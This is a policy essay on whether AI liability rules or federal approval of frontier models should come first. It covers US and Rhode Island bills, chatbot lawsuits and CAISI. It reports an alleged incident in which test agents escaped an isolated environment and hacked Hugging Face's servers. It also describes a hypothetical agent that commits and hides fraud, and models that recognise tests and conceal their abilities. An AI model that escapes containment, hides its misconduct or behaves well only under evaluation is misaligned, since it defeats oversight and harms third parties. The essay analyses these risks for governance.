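Trahan has put her liability rules in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which she released in October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties are people like the bank, who never agreed to use the product. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that on the day Trahan released her bill, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants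 both the government and independent experts to oversee frontier models constantly.

Liability and oversight are in separate bills, so the order would depend on which bill could get enough votes first. Trahan introduced the oversight bill first, but Congress might not pass it first.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced an older bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would settle nationwide whether AI systems are products or services by defining them as products, and it would create a federal right to sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. States could still adopt stronger protections. Unlike the British insurance rule for automated vehicles, the bill would let plaintiffs sue without waiting for a regulator to approve or list anything.

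Interest in liability grew after the Hugging Face attack. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan group of senators who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The senators argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

Senate negotiators have also worked on a draft that combines several of these ideas. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care works as a liability rule only if victims can sue for compensation when a company breaches it. If only an agency could enforce the duty and the override covered state tort claims, the bank would be worse off than it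 is today.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but would not let it block them. A developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains in a critique. The 1938 drug act likewise let a company proceed if the FDA missed its deadline, but the FDA could at least refuse an application.

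The evaluation would therefore matter only if CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. The Institute for Security and Technology also questions the plan to rely on private assessors, who would have to build their capacity from scratch. It suggests that the government might do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers.

OpenAI's blueprint would keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. Liability matters more here than it would under a licensing system because CAISI could not veto a release. If CAISI found that an agent was good at stealing from banks and the company released it anyway, the finding would be strong evidence of negligence. The threat of that lawsuit would have to deter dangerous releases, but it would be a weak deterrent for any harm larger than the developer could pay for.

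OpenAI later endorsed the FRONTIER Act, CBS News reported in September (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The version then before Congress would have required outside assessments and overridden some state safety laws, but it would have created no new liability to victims.

### The remaining fight over state law

Hashim and Irwin predicted in October that none of these bills would pass in 2026, and that even a Democratic Congress would need some Republican votes. Those votes may depend on preempting state rules for frontier models. Hashim and Irwin quote the policy analyst Adam Thierer as saying there will be no compromise unless Cantwell gets "serious about preemption."

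A bill that leaves state law alone today could therefore return with a preemption clause in 2027. Victims could keep their claims if negotiators limited the clause to state licensing and disclosure rules. But if negotiators borrowed the word "requirement" from the medical device statute and didn't mention lawsuits, defendants could make the argument that defeated Charles Riegel's claim.

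## The argument for putting liability first

Some people want legislators to pass liability rules now and leave approval until later, if they adopt it at all. Their argument has five premises:

1. Experts disagree too much about the risks of AI to write sound approval standards now.
2. Liability doesn't need them to agree beforehand, because developers pay only for harm that actually happens.
3. Developers know more about their models than regulators do.
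4. Lawsuits bring out evidence that governments can later use to write standards.
5. Courts already exist, but an agency that can approve frontier models does not.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the case for the first three. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that liability is a better approach than approval and should be the "backbone" of AI governance. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they think tort law could serve as a stopgap until regulation arrives, especially if legislatures improve it. Both views support passing liability rules soon. On Weil's view approval might never be needed, while on the stopgap view legislators should be working on regulation in the meantime.

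### An agent that turns to fraud

Weil, who helped design Rhode Island's SB 358, explains the bill with an example much like the attack on the bank. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities. It also hides the fraud, so even a careful user would not notice or prevent it.

The victims have no good claim against the user. A negligence claim against the developer may fail too, because the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the fraud. Perhaps none was known.

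Federal hacking law has a similar gap. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reports that the federal appeals court ruled that a person, rather than an AI agent, does the "accessing" that the statute prohibits. He notes that the hard part is working out which person.

SB 358 would require the victims to prove that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been. The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, and protected only people who were not using the model.

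Fraud requires intent, so a developer might argue that software can't commit it. Under the bill, courts would presume that the agent had the state of mind a human would have had when acting the same way, unless the developer rebuts that presumption. TechNet (2026), a technology industry group, called the presumption an "unworkable legal fiction" when the bill returned that year. But a court can use it to classify what the agent did without believing that the agent has a mind.

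TechNet also called the bill's strict liability "unprecedented", which is an exaggeration. The developer has a defence if the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. A developer can therefore be liable without being at fault, but only if the model fell below that standard. Employers are already liable in much the same way for wrongs their employees commit at work.

A more serious weakness is that the 2025 text covered only injuries that would count as "actual harm" in an ordinary negligence claim, and a developer could argue that purely financial losses don't qualify. The victims could reply that the economic-loss rule limits who owes a duty, not what counts as harm. If they lost that argument, the bill would fail in Weil's own example, and the bank would get nothing either.

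The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) drops this wording, the size threshold and the restriction to non-users. But it also turns the human standard of care into an absolute defence, including against ordinary negligence claims. A developer could carelessly leave out a cheap safeguard and still avoid liability if its model did as well as a careful person would. The bill is meant to extend liability, but it would reduce it in such cases. The drafting also needs work, because the defences apply to "covered models", a term the new text no longer defines.

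Neither version of the bill has passed. A committee held SB 358 for further study in March 2025, according to Open States. BillTrack50 records the same outcome for a 2026 version a year later.

### Strict liability or negligence

Weil prefers strict liability because courts ask narrow questions about negligence. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects that courts would similarly check whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it.

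Suppose a company's planned release would cause $300 million of expected harm even with the usual safeguards. Extra safety research costing $50 million would cut this to $100 million, but no other developer does such research. A court would probably not find the company careless for skipping it, so negligence law gives the company little reason to pay for it. Under strict liability, the research would save the company $200 million in expected damages. The company would still face $150 million in research costs and remaining expected damages, so it would not go ahead if the release would earn less than that.

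The example shows that strict liability gives a developer an incentive to invest in safety, at least if the developer can pay and expects to be sued. Such a developer saves the money it would have paid for each accident it prevents, so TechNet is wrong to claim that strict liability removes its incentive.

A better objection, from Henry and colleagues' model, is that full liability is too harsh when other people share in the benefits. This is why Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability is more likely than negligence to discourage useful innovation. Weil replies that if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, developers will still have strong incentives to invest after paying for the harm. That is probably true of the industry as a whole, but less convincing for a developer that gives its model away. TechNet points out that such a developer could be liable for injuries caused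 by someone else's version of the model, which it neither controlled nor knew about.

### Whether liability avoids the disagreement

Approval requires officials to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and Weil argues that they can't do this well while experts disagree about the basic facts. Under liability, a developer pays a lot if the pessimists turn out to be right and little if they are wrong.

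However, legislators have to agree to pass a strict liability statute, and Rhode Island's haven't. Those who think the risks are overblown have little reason to vote for one. Ordinary negligence law doesn't need a vote, but it needs a standard of reasonable care, which raises much of the same disagreement about the risks.

Disagreement about the risk also creates a problem under liability, because each developer acts on its own estimate and the most optimistic developers release the most. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the value of the prize.

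Five hypothetical developers have equally dangerous models. Each release would be worth $1 billion, all of which would go to the developer. They estimate the expected harm at $0.5 billion, $0.8 billion, $1.5 billion, $2 billion and $2.7 billion. The first two release their models. If the average estimate of $1.5 billion is correct, each release makes society $0.5 billion worse off on average, even if the developers eventually pay every victim in full. An insurer with a more realistic estimate could correct this by charging higher premiums, but only if developers had to buy cover.

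Weil also argues that approval gives a company little reason to keep improving safety once it has permission. This is too strong, because an agency can withdraw permission. Boeing and Cruise both lost more when regulators stopped them than they did from compensating victims.

### Harms that escape liability

To be compensated, a victim has to know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Van der Merwe and colleagues also doubt that tort law can do much about election interference or damage to public debate, which rarely physically injure an individual or damage their property.

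Even when victims know which model harmed them, they may struggle to prove why it did. TechNet says it is exceptionally difficult to trace an injury to a specific development decision, because training data, later modifications and users' instructions all affect what a model does. That is a good objection to relying on negligence, but a weaker one to SB 358. Under the bill, the victim has to show that the agent's conduct caused the injury, but does not have to identify the decision that led to that conduct.

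Very large harms are the hardest problem for the argument. A developer can't pay for a harm greater than its assets, and van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability when it looks "enormous" or "indeterminate". Learning from lawsuits also works only if early accidents are small enough to recover from. Punitive damages for smaller accidents could give developers a stronger incentive to prevent a catastrophe, but they can't undo one.

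Near misses create the opposite difficulty. If an agent gets into a power company's network and leaves without damaging anything, the developer may owe almost nothing, even though the incident shows that much worse could have happened.

### What developers know and what they write down

Weil was answering Frazier, who had criticised state liability laws and who thinks governments have limited expertise in AI. Weil agrees that their expertise is limited but sees this as a reason to favour liability, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the companies that understand the technology best.

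But a company may use its knowledge to avoid being sued rather than to avoid doing harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers might not investigate or document risks properly, for fear that plaintiffs will use the records to prove negligence. Strict liability largely removes this motive, because the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. If punitive damages were available, a company might still worry about what its files revealed.

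Legislatures could also require developers to keep records. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for the states, would make developers keep test results, logs of model behaviour and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce these records, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case. This is a sensible answer to the problem, but the legislature would have to decide which tests and logs matter, and that is a small part of the work that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

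### What the chatbot cases have decided

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose teenage son killed himself after using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the case to continue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

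The companies had also argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* that the judge said they had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. The free speech defence would be much weaker for an agent that breaks into a bank, since theft isn't speech even when a language model carries it out.

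The ruling didn't find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death, and no jury will decide either question. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits. The judge dismissed the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies*, 2026), so other developers have no judgment from this case about which safeguards a chatbot for teenagers should have.

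Van der Merwe and colleagues predicted this problem. Most viable tort claims settle, and the rest can take years or decades to reach a final judgment. They also note that the threat of long litigation can itself make companies more careful. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some chatbot companies have already changed their practices to prepare for possible investigations.

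OpenAI faces many more suits. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Both rulings were procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

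Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In October 2026, 17 months after the Character.AI ruling, OpenAI asked another federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so companies can keep making this argument until appeals courts or legislatures settle the question, as one sentence in the Future of Life Institute's bill would.

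State attorneys general have sued as well. Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot company, Character Technologies, early in 2026. Florida followed in June with a ten-count complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that includes negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI (Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). The states say ChatGPT harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. These remain allegations, and OpenAI says it has built in protections for children.

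### The Hugging Face break-in

California's suit is the most relevant to the bank. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED, the models were told to hack, but not to attack another company. They escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests.

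So for several days OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. It probably knew far more about the models than any regulator did, but a company can't respond to the threat of liability for something it hasn't noticed. The victim might also have found it very hard to identify OpenAI as the developer if the company had never made the connection or had kept quiet about it.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, and state officials soon started asking questions. Iowa Attorney General (2026) published a letter to the company from several states on August 4. Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena later that month, and California served one at the end of September. California sued on November 16.

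California's complaint, which no court has yet tested, alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that the company ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations.

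This is mixed evidence that lawsuits produce information. OpenAI published its reports before California sued, and the figure of 80 incidents apparently came from the state's investigation, so neither required a trial. The investigators also had subpoena powers that an ordinary victim lacks until a suit begins. If they still got as little information as they claim, a private plaintiff could expect a long fight. But the complaint made the figure public, and a judge may now order OpenAI to hand over more.

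California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, restore money that people lost and make the company give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the court's orders could matter far more than the penalties. If a judge told OpenAI how to test its models, the court would be doing part of a safety regulator's job, but for only one company.

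SB 358 might not have helped Hugging Face. The 2025 version applies only if the user could not reasonably have anticipated what the model did. A developer testing its own model is arguably the user, and California says the attack was foreseeable. If California is right, Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Weil's bill works best for accidents after release, when the user and the developer are different parties.

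### How soon courts can act

Rhode Island's liability bills would have taken effect on passage. The Future of Life Institute's liability proposal would take effect 90 days after enactment and would cover harm that occurs after that, even from models already on the market. Both would take effect much sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act, which would take 18 months.

Courts can also act quickly when a request is narrow. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. About a week later, a California judge ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The judge didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

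Deciding a liability suit takes much longer than filing one. If Congress created an agency with an 18-month start-up period, the agency might well be working before a suit filed on the same day reached judgment. A new liability rule can still serve as a stopgap, because it can influence developers as soon as they expect to pay under it. But the rule has to be clear from the start. A statute that leaves courts to work out whether a model is a product, or what reasonable care requires, gives developers much less guidance in the years before the agency is working.

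The government can also already do more than the premise implies. CAISI can't block a release, but it tests frontier models, so an approval agency wouldn't have to start from nothing.

### Frazier's case against early state liability

Kevin Frazier, an AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, opposes letting the states go first. By Weil's account, Frazier supported a ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI rules, which the House had included in a 2025 budget bill. He thinks inconsistent state liability laws would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. He also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while social norms about AI are still forming, and he doubts that judges and state governments have the technical expertise to apply it consistently.

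Weil answers that the basic principles of negligence are much the same in every state, and that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem "entirely" because it doesn't require companies to do anything in particular. Developers wouldn't face conflicting instructions, but states could still disagree about who has to pay, to whom and for what. Rhode Island's bills, introduced only 13 months apart, differ on whether users can claim and which developers are covered. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over criminals' misuse of AI, as they already do over gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings.

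Frazier's concern about smaller developers applies much more to the 2026 version of the bill than to the 2025 version, which mostly covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training a model. The 2026 version could cover a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model, which means giving it extra training. Restoring the $100 million threshold would deal with most of this concern.

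Congress could deal with the patchwork by writing a single national liability rule, and Weil accepts there is an argument for this. But he thinks Congress's record on technology makes it a mistake to count on federal legislation, so he doesn't think the states should wait for it.

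## The argument for putting approval first

Weil wants states to act on liability without waiting for Congress, but supporters of approval can hardly avoid waiting. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, concludes that approval is unlikely to work state by state and so needs a federal statute.

Supporters want Congress to start with approval because some of the harms AI might cause are irreversible. If a model helps terrorists start a pandemic, awarding damages will not bring back the dead. Approval can prevent such harm only if officials can recognise a dangerous model before its release and the government can build a competent agency in time. Supporters also expect developers that have to prove their models safe to do safety research they would otherwise skip, and they expect official standards to help courts later decide what counts as reasonable care.

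Some of the political pressure is for measures weaker than approval. In September 2026 Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. In their letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), they call for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. They don't explicitly ask for a licence, so a strict audit law might satisfy them.

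### What approval needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The veto makes companies test more, because a regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a company would need to convince itself to launch. It also gives drug companies a reason to keep the regulator's trust, because they profit most from their newest drugs and will need approval for the next one. AI developers replace their leading models even faster, so they would have a similar reason to stay on good terms with an agency.

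Carpenter and Ezell then ask which features of the drug industry make approval possible, and whether frontier AI shares them.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | Doubtful, because small changes can alter a model's risks |
| Companies that officials can identify | Yes | Mostly, because few companies train frontier models |
| Tests for known dangers | Long experience with risks such as liver damage | Largely missing for catastrophic risks |
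| Testing that officials can observe | Companies register drugs before human trials | Developers share limited information |
| Few ways around the rules | Insurers help to exclude unapproved drugs | Large training runs are hard to hide, but developers could move abroad |

They consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle to approval. But they don't say that approval is impossible for AI, or that it is optimal for AI or even for drugs. They think some of the missing conditions could develop, partly through lighter rules such as incident reporting. Drug regulation developed this way over most of a century. They also recognize that waiting is a problem because the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from.

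They observe that once a drug is on the market, the regulator relies on doctors and the tort system to help control how people use it. This counts against adopting approval before liability, because tort law was already in place when American drug approval began, but the liability rules for harm caused by AI agents are still unsettled.

### How *Certified Safe* would approve a model

*Certified Safe* bases its scheme on the FAA's certification of aircraft. A new federal agency would supervise a model from its planning onwards:

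1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only models above 10²⁶ calculations normally go further.
2. Before training, the developer predicts the model's abilities at several stages, describes its safety measures and shows that its data centers are secure. It can't start without permission.
3. During training, the developer tests the unfinished model against those predictions. A board of officials and independent experts can pause training if the model is much more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer settle what the finished model must prove.
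4. After training, the developer runs a set of tests for each requirement, and the agency checks the results before deciding on release.
5. After release, the developer has to follow the conditions of its approval, and the agency continues to monitor the model.

The scheme's effect would depend mostly on its list of requirements. Aircraft rules can be very precise. One, for example, requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after a landing. *Certified Safe* says AI requirements should be specific and testable too, but it doesn't supply them, and says a sufficient list would probably be longer than the report itself. It also warns that a very specific list could miss dangers while creating an illusion of safety. Congress could therefore pass this scheme before anyone knew what a developer would have to prove.

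*Certified Safe* gives liability a secondary role for three reasons. Frontier models are so poorly understood that negligence is hard to prove, the largest harms would bankrupt the companies responsible, and courts are unlikely to penalise a company for following industry practice, so companies have little reason to invent better safeguards. *Certified Safe* credits Weil for these points, although Weil uses the problems with negligence to argue for strict liability, which would largely solve them. But strict liability can't make a bankrupt company pay, so of the three reasons, only the size of the harm favours approval over every kind of liability.

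### What a passed test proves

Testers could run an AI agent thousands of times in a simulated bank. If it never attacks the bank in 1,500 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that it attacks in fewer than one in 500 runs of the same kind. An agent that customers use a million times a day could still attack almost 2,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without an attack.

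Even that assumes the agent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the world. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, a think-tank article, warns that a capable model could realise it is being tested and hide its dangerous abilities. Early signs of this had already appeared when the article was published. Carpenter and Ezell likewise worry that training may encourage models to behave well mainly during tests.

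This could greatly reduce the value of approval. In the earlier example, each release had a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, so the expected harm was $5 billion. If testing catches four out of five dangerous models and the agency blocks them, expected harm falls to $1 billion. But if half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, testing catches only two in five, and expected harm falls only to $3 billion. Approval would still prevent $2 billion of expected harm per release, but officials would be clearing dangerous models three times as often as they thought.

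Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the financial stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Failing a test is therefore much better evidence of danger than passing one is of safety. If an agent breaks into the simulated bank, officials know that it can, but they may learn little if it doesn't. The result of the review then depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers had to prove safety, an agency that applied the rule literally might have to block nearly every frontier model, but if the agency had to prove danger, it would be in the FDA's position before 1962.

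Giving developers the burden of proving safety would encourage them to improve the tests, as supporters expect, but a legal requirement can't create the necessary science by itself. The FDA's standards improved alongside pharmacology, statistics and cancer research, and *Certified Safe* lists better testing methods as an urgent prerequisite for approval to work.

The statute could also discourage research if legislators wrote it badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if the rules applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. A threshold based on computing power or spending avoids this problem because it applies whether or not a developer has looked.

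### Danger before and after release

A requirement that applied only at release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, an agency would have examined OpenAI's safety measures before training began, but it might have missed the weakness that let the agents escape, as OpenAI did.

A developer could also use a model internally without telling anyone. *Certified Safe* treats this as a serious enforcement problem and recommends protecting and rewarding employees who report it.

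A model that was safe enough when it was approved may not stay that way. CFG cites research in which further training removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe models that perform better with more computing power to think about a question, so a user with a large budget could get abilities that the agency's tests never revealed.

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) reports in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers themselves release updates to their models almost every week. If five developers each updated one model weekly, an agency would face 260 new versions a year, whereas *Certified Safe* expects only a few projects a year. The agency could exempt minor updates, as the FDA does for approved devices, but it would need a reliable way to tell which were minor.

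### Approving a model or regulating a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that regulation should focus mainly on the company, writing that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se." A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next, but a bank's mistakes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. They think an AI developer is more like the bank, because it might let a rival government steal a secret training method, or might combine two models that are dangerous only together.

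Their sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They don't say exactly what these developers should have to do, but their approach is compatible with approval. The government could license a company, suspend its licence after a serious failure (as California did with Cruise's permits), and still require approval for each major release. Rules for companies could also start sooner than rules for models, because officials can inspect a company's security before experts agree on how to measure a model's danger.

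But a spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and a fixed computing threshold has a similar problem. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that training a model with the abilities implied by its threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost only $1 million by 2028. Officials could lower the threshold to catch such models, but then they would have many more models to review.

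### Who would do the testing

CAISI is the obvious place to start building an agency, but it is small and unstable. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the center still has no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

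If each employee costs $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for at most 40 people. That might be enough to examine the few frontier models that companies release each year, provided the staff had enough computing power and full access to the models. It wouldn't be enough to supervise the companies continuously. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

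Congress could increase the center's budget tenfold for $100 million a year, which is small compared with the harms the center would be trying to prevent. Protecting its independence would be harder. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money.

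Existing federal testing relies heavily on the National Security Agency (NSA). Under the June 2026 executive order, the government asks developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before the models go to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. The government would still make the final decision.

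Using these centers would be much quicker than building a new agency and would avoid some of the problems with private verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest too heavily on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors, which should reduce the conflict of interest that Boeing's staff faced when they checked their employer's aircraft.

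*Certified Safe* raises other doubts about private regulators. A few projects a year might not support a competitive market, rival regulators would have little reason to share what they learned, and a developer would have to trust a small private firm with an extremely valuable model. A fund for assessors could keep them in business but wouldn't secure their computers.

### Ball's case against a central regulator

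Ball thinks a central regulator would be a mistake even if Congress designed it well. Regulators depend on the companies they oversee for technical knowledge, so the companies can shape the rules. Other industries would lobby the agency too. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and many other professionals, who could press for rules that make AI less useful, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check its work.

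He also expects Congress to provide too little money. He points to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which was underfunded even though the controls often had support from both parties. He adds that agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and that companies may not share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them. Ball would prefer several competing private bodies authorised by the government.

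CAISI's budget supports his prediction about money. Lobbying by other professions seems easier to manage, because Congress could limit the agency to catastrophic risks. The agency would then have no power over legal advice, for example, so it couldn't protect lawyers from competition.

Influence by AI companies is harder to prevent, and it can begin before an agency exists. In the October 2026 article *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today, though this is one journalist's opinion of a draft. Companies can also lobby over liability bills, so their influence on legislation isn't a reason to put liability first. Their continuing influence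 over an agency's decisions is a greater problem for approval, as the accusations against the FAA after the 737 MAX crashes illustrate.

### Delay, large firms and what happens after approval

*Certified Safe* admits that delay is a serious problem and may be hard to reduce without making reviews less reliable. It proposes saving time by having officials plan the tests while the developer trains the model. It notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. For AI, 11 months would still be far too long, since in the earlier example a review of more than two months did more harm than good.

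Approval also tends to favour large, established companies, which can afford the process and have experience with it. *Certified Safe* argues that this is easy to solve, because few small companies would exceed the computing threshold and the government could subsidise those that did. That is hard to reconcile with its own cost projection. If training a model with dangerous abilities costs only $1 million by 2028, an agency that tries to cover all such models will deal with many small companies, some of which might spend more on applying than on training.

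Weil is partly right to object that approval gives companies little reason to keep improving safety. A developer that expects to apply again soon has a reason to keep the agency's trust, but drug companies have the same reason and often neglect their obligations. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI agency could grant permission for a limited period and refuse to renew it until the developer supplied any missing evidence.

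### Whether official standards would help the courts

*Certified Safe* would put its general requirements in federal regulations, so the bank's lawyers could point to them when arguing about reasonable care.

The government's current testing is much less useful to courts. Its benchmark for hacking ability is classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. A jury can't fault a developer for falling short of a standard that neither side's lawyers can show the jury. Officials may need to keep the test questions secret for security, but they could still publish the precautions they expect from a developer whose model turns out to be good at hacking.

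Even public standards would come too late for some victims. If Congress passed an approval statute in 2027 and the agency published its first requirements in 2029, a bank attacked in 2028 would still have to sue under today's law.

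## The argument for enacting both together, and how to join them

One reason to enact liability and approval together is that courts could apply a new liability rule while the agency was still writing its approval requirements. The bank attacked in 2028 would be better off if Congress had put both in the same statute. Another reason is that liability and approval fail in different ways.

Approval can restrain a developer that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, and it holds optimistic developers to the same requirements as cautious ones. Liability makes up for some of approval's weaknesses. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a court can judge an accident on its own facts even if the official rules are out of date, and companies may find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency. Damages also make it more expensive to break a safety rule, which is most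 useful when officials are unlikely to notice the violation.

Suppose a developer could save $10 million by skipping a required test. The fine is $50 million, but the agency catches only one offender in ten, so the expected fine is $5 million and the developer skips the test. Now suppose the developer must also pay for any accident, and skipping the test raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. That adds $10 million in expected damages. Skipping the test would then cost the developer $15 million on average, more than the $10 million it saves, so it runs the test.

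Drafting the rules together also lets legislators decide how an approval affects lawsuits before AI developers come to depend on legal protection. Congress left that question unclear for medical devices in 1976, and 32 years later the Supreme Court protected the makers of fully approved devices from many lawsuits. A legislature that tried to remove that protection now would face opposition from an organised industry.

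### Objections to a joint statute

A developer could spend months satisfying an agency and then lose in court over a risk that the agency had accepted. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the law already eases this double burden, because a developer can use its compliance as evidence that it was careful. That helps under negligence but not under true strict liability. Economic models of joint use offer a more general answer, which is that the regulator can set a lower standard because lawsuits also give developers a reason to take care. The double burden would be worst if the agency set its requirements without accounting for liability.

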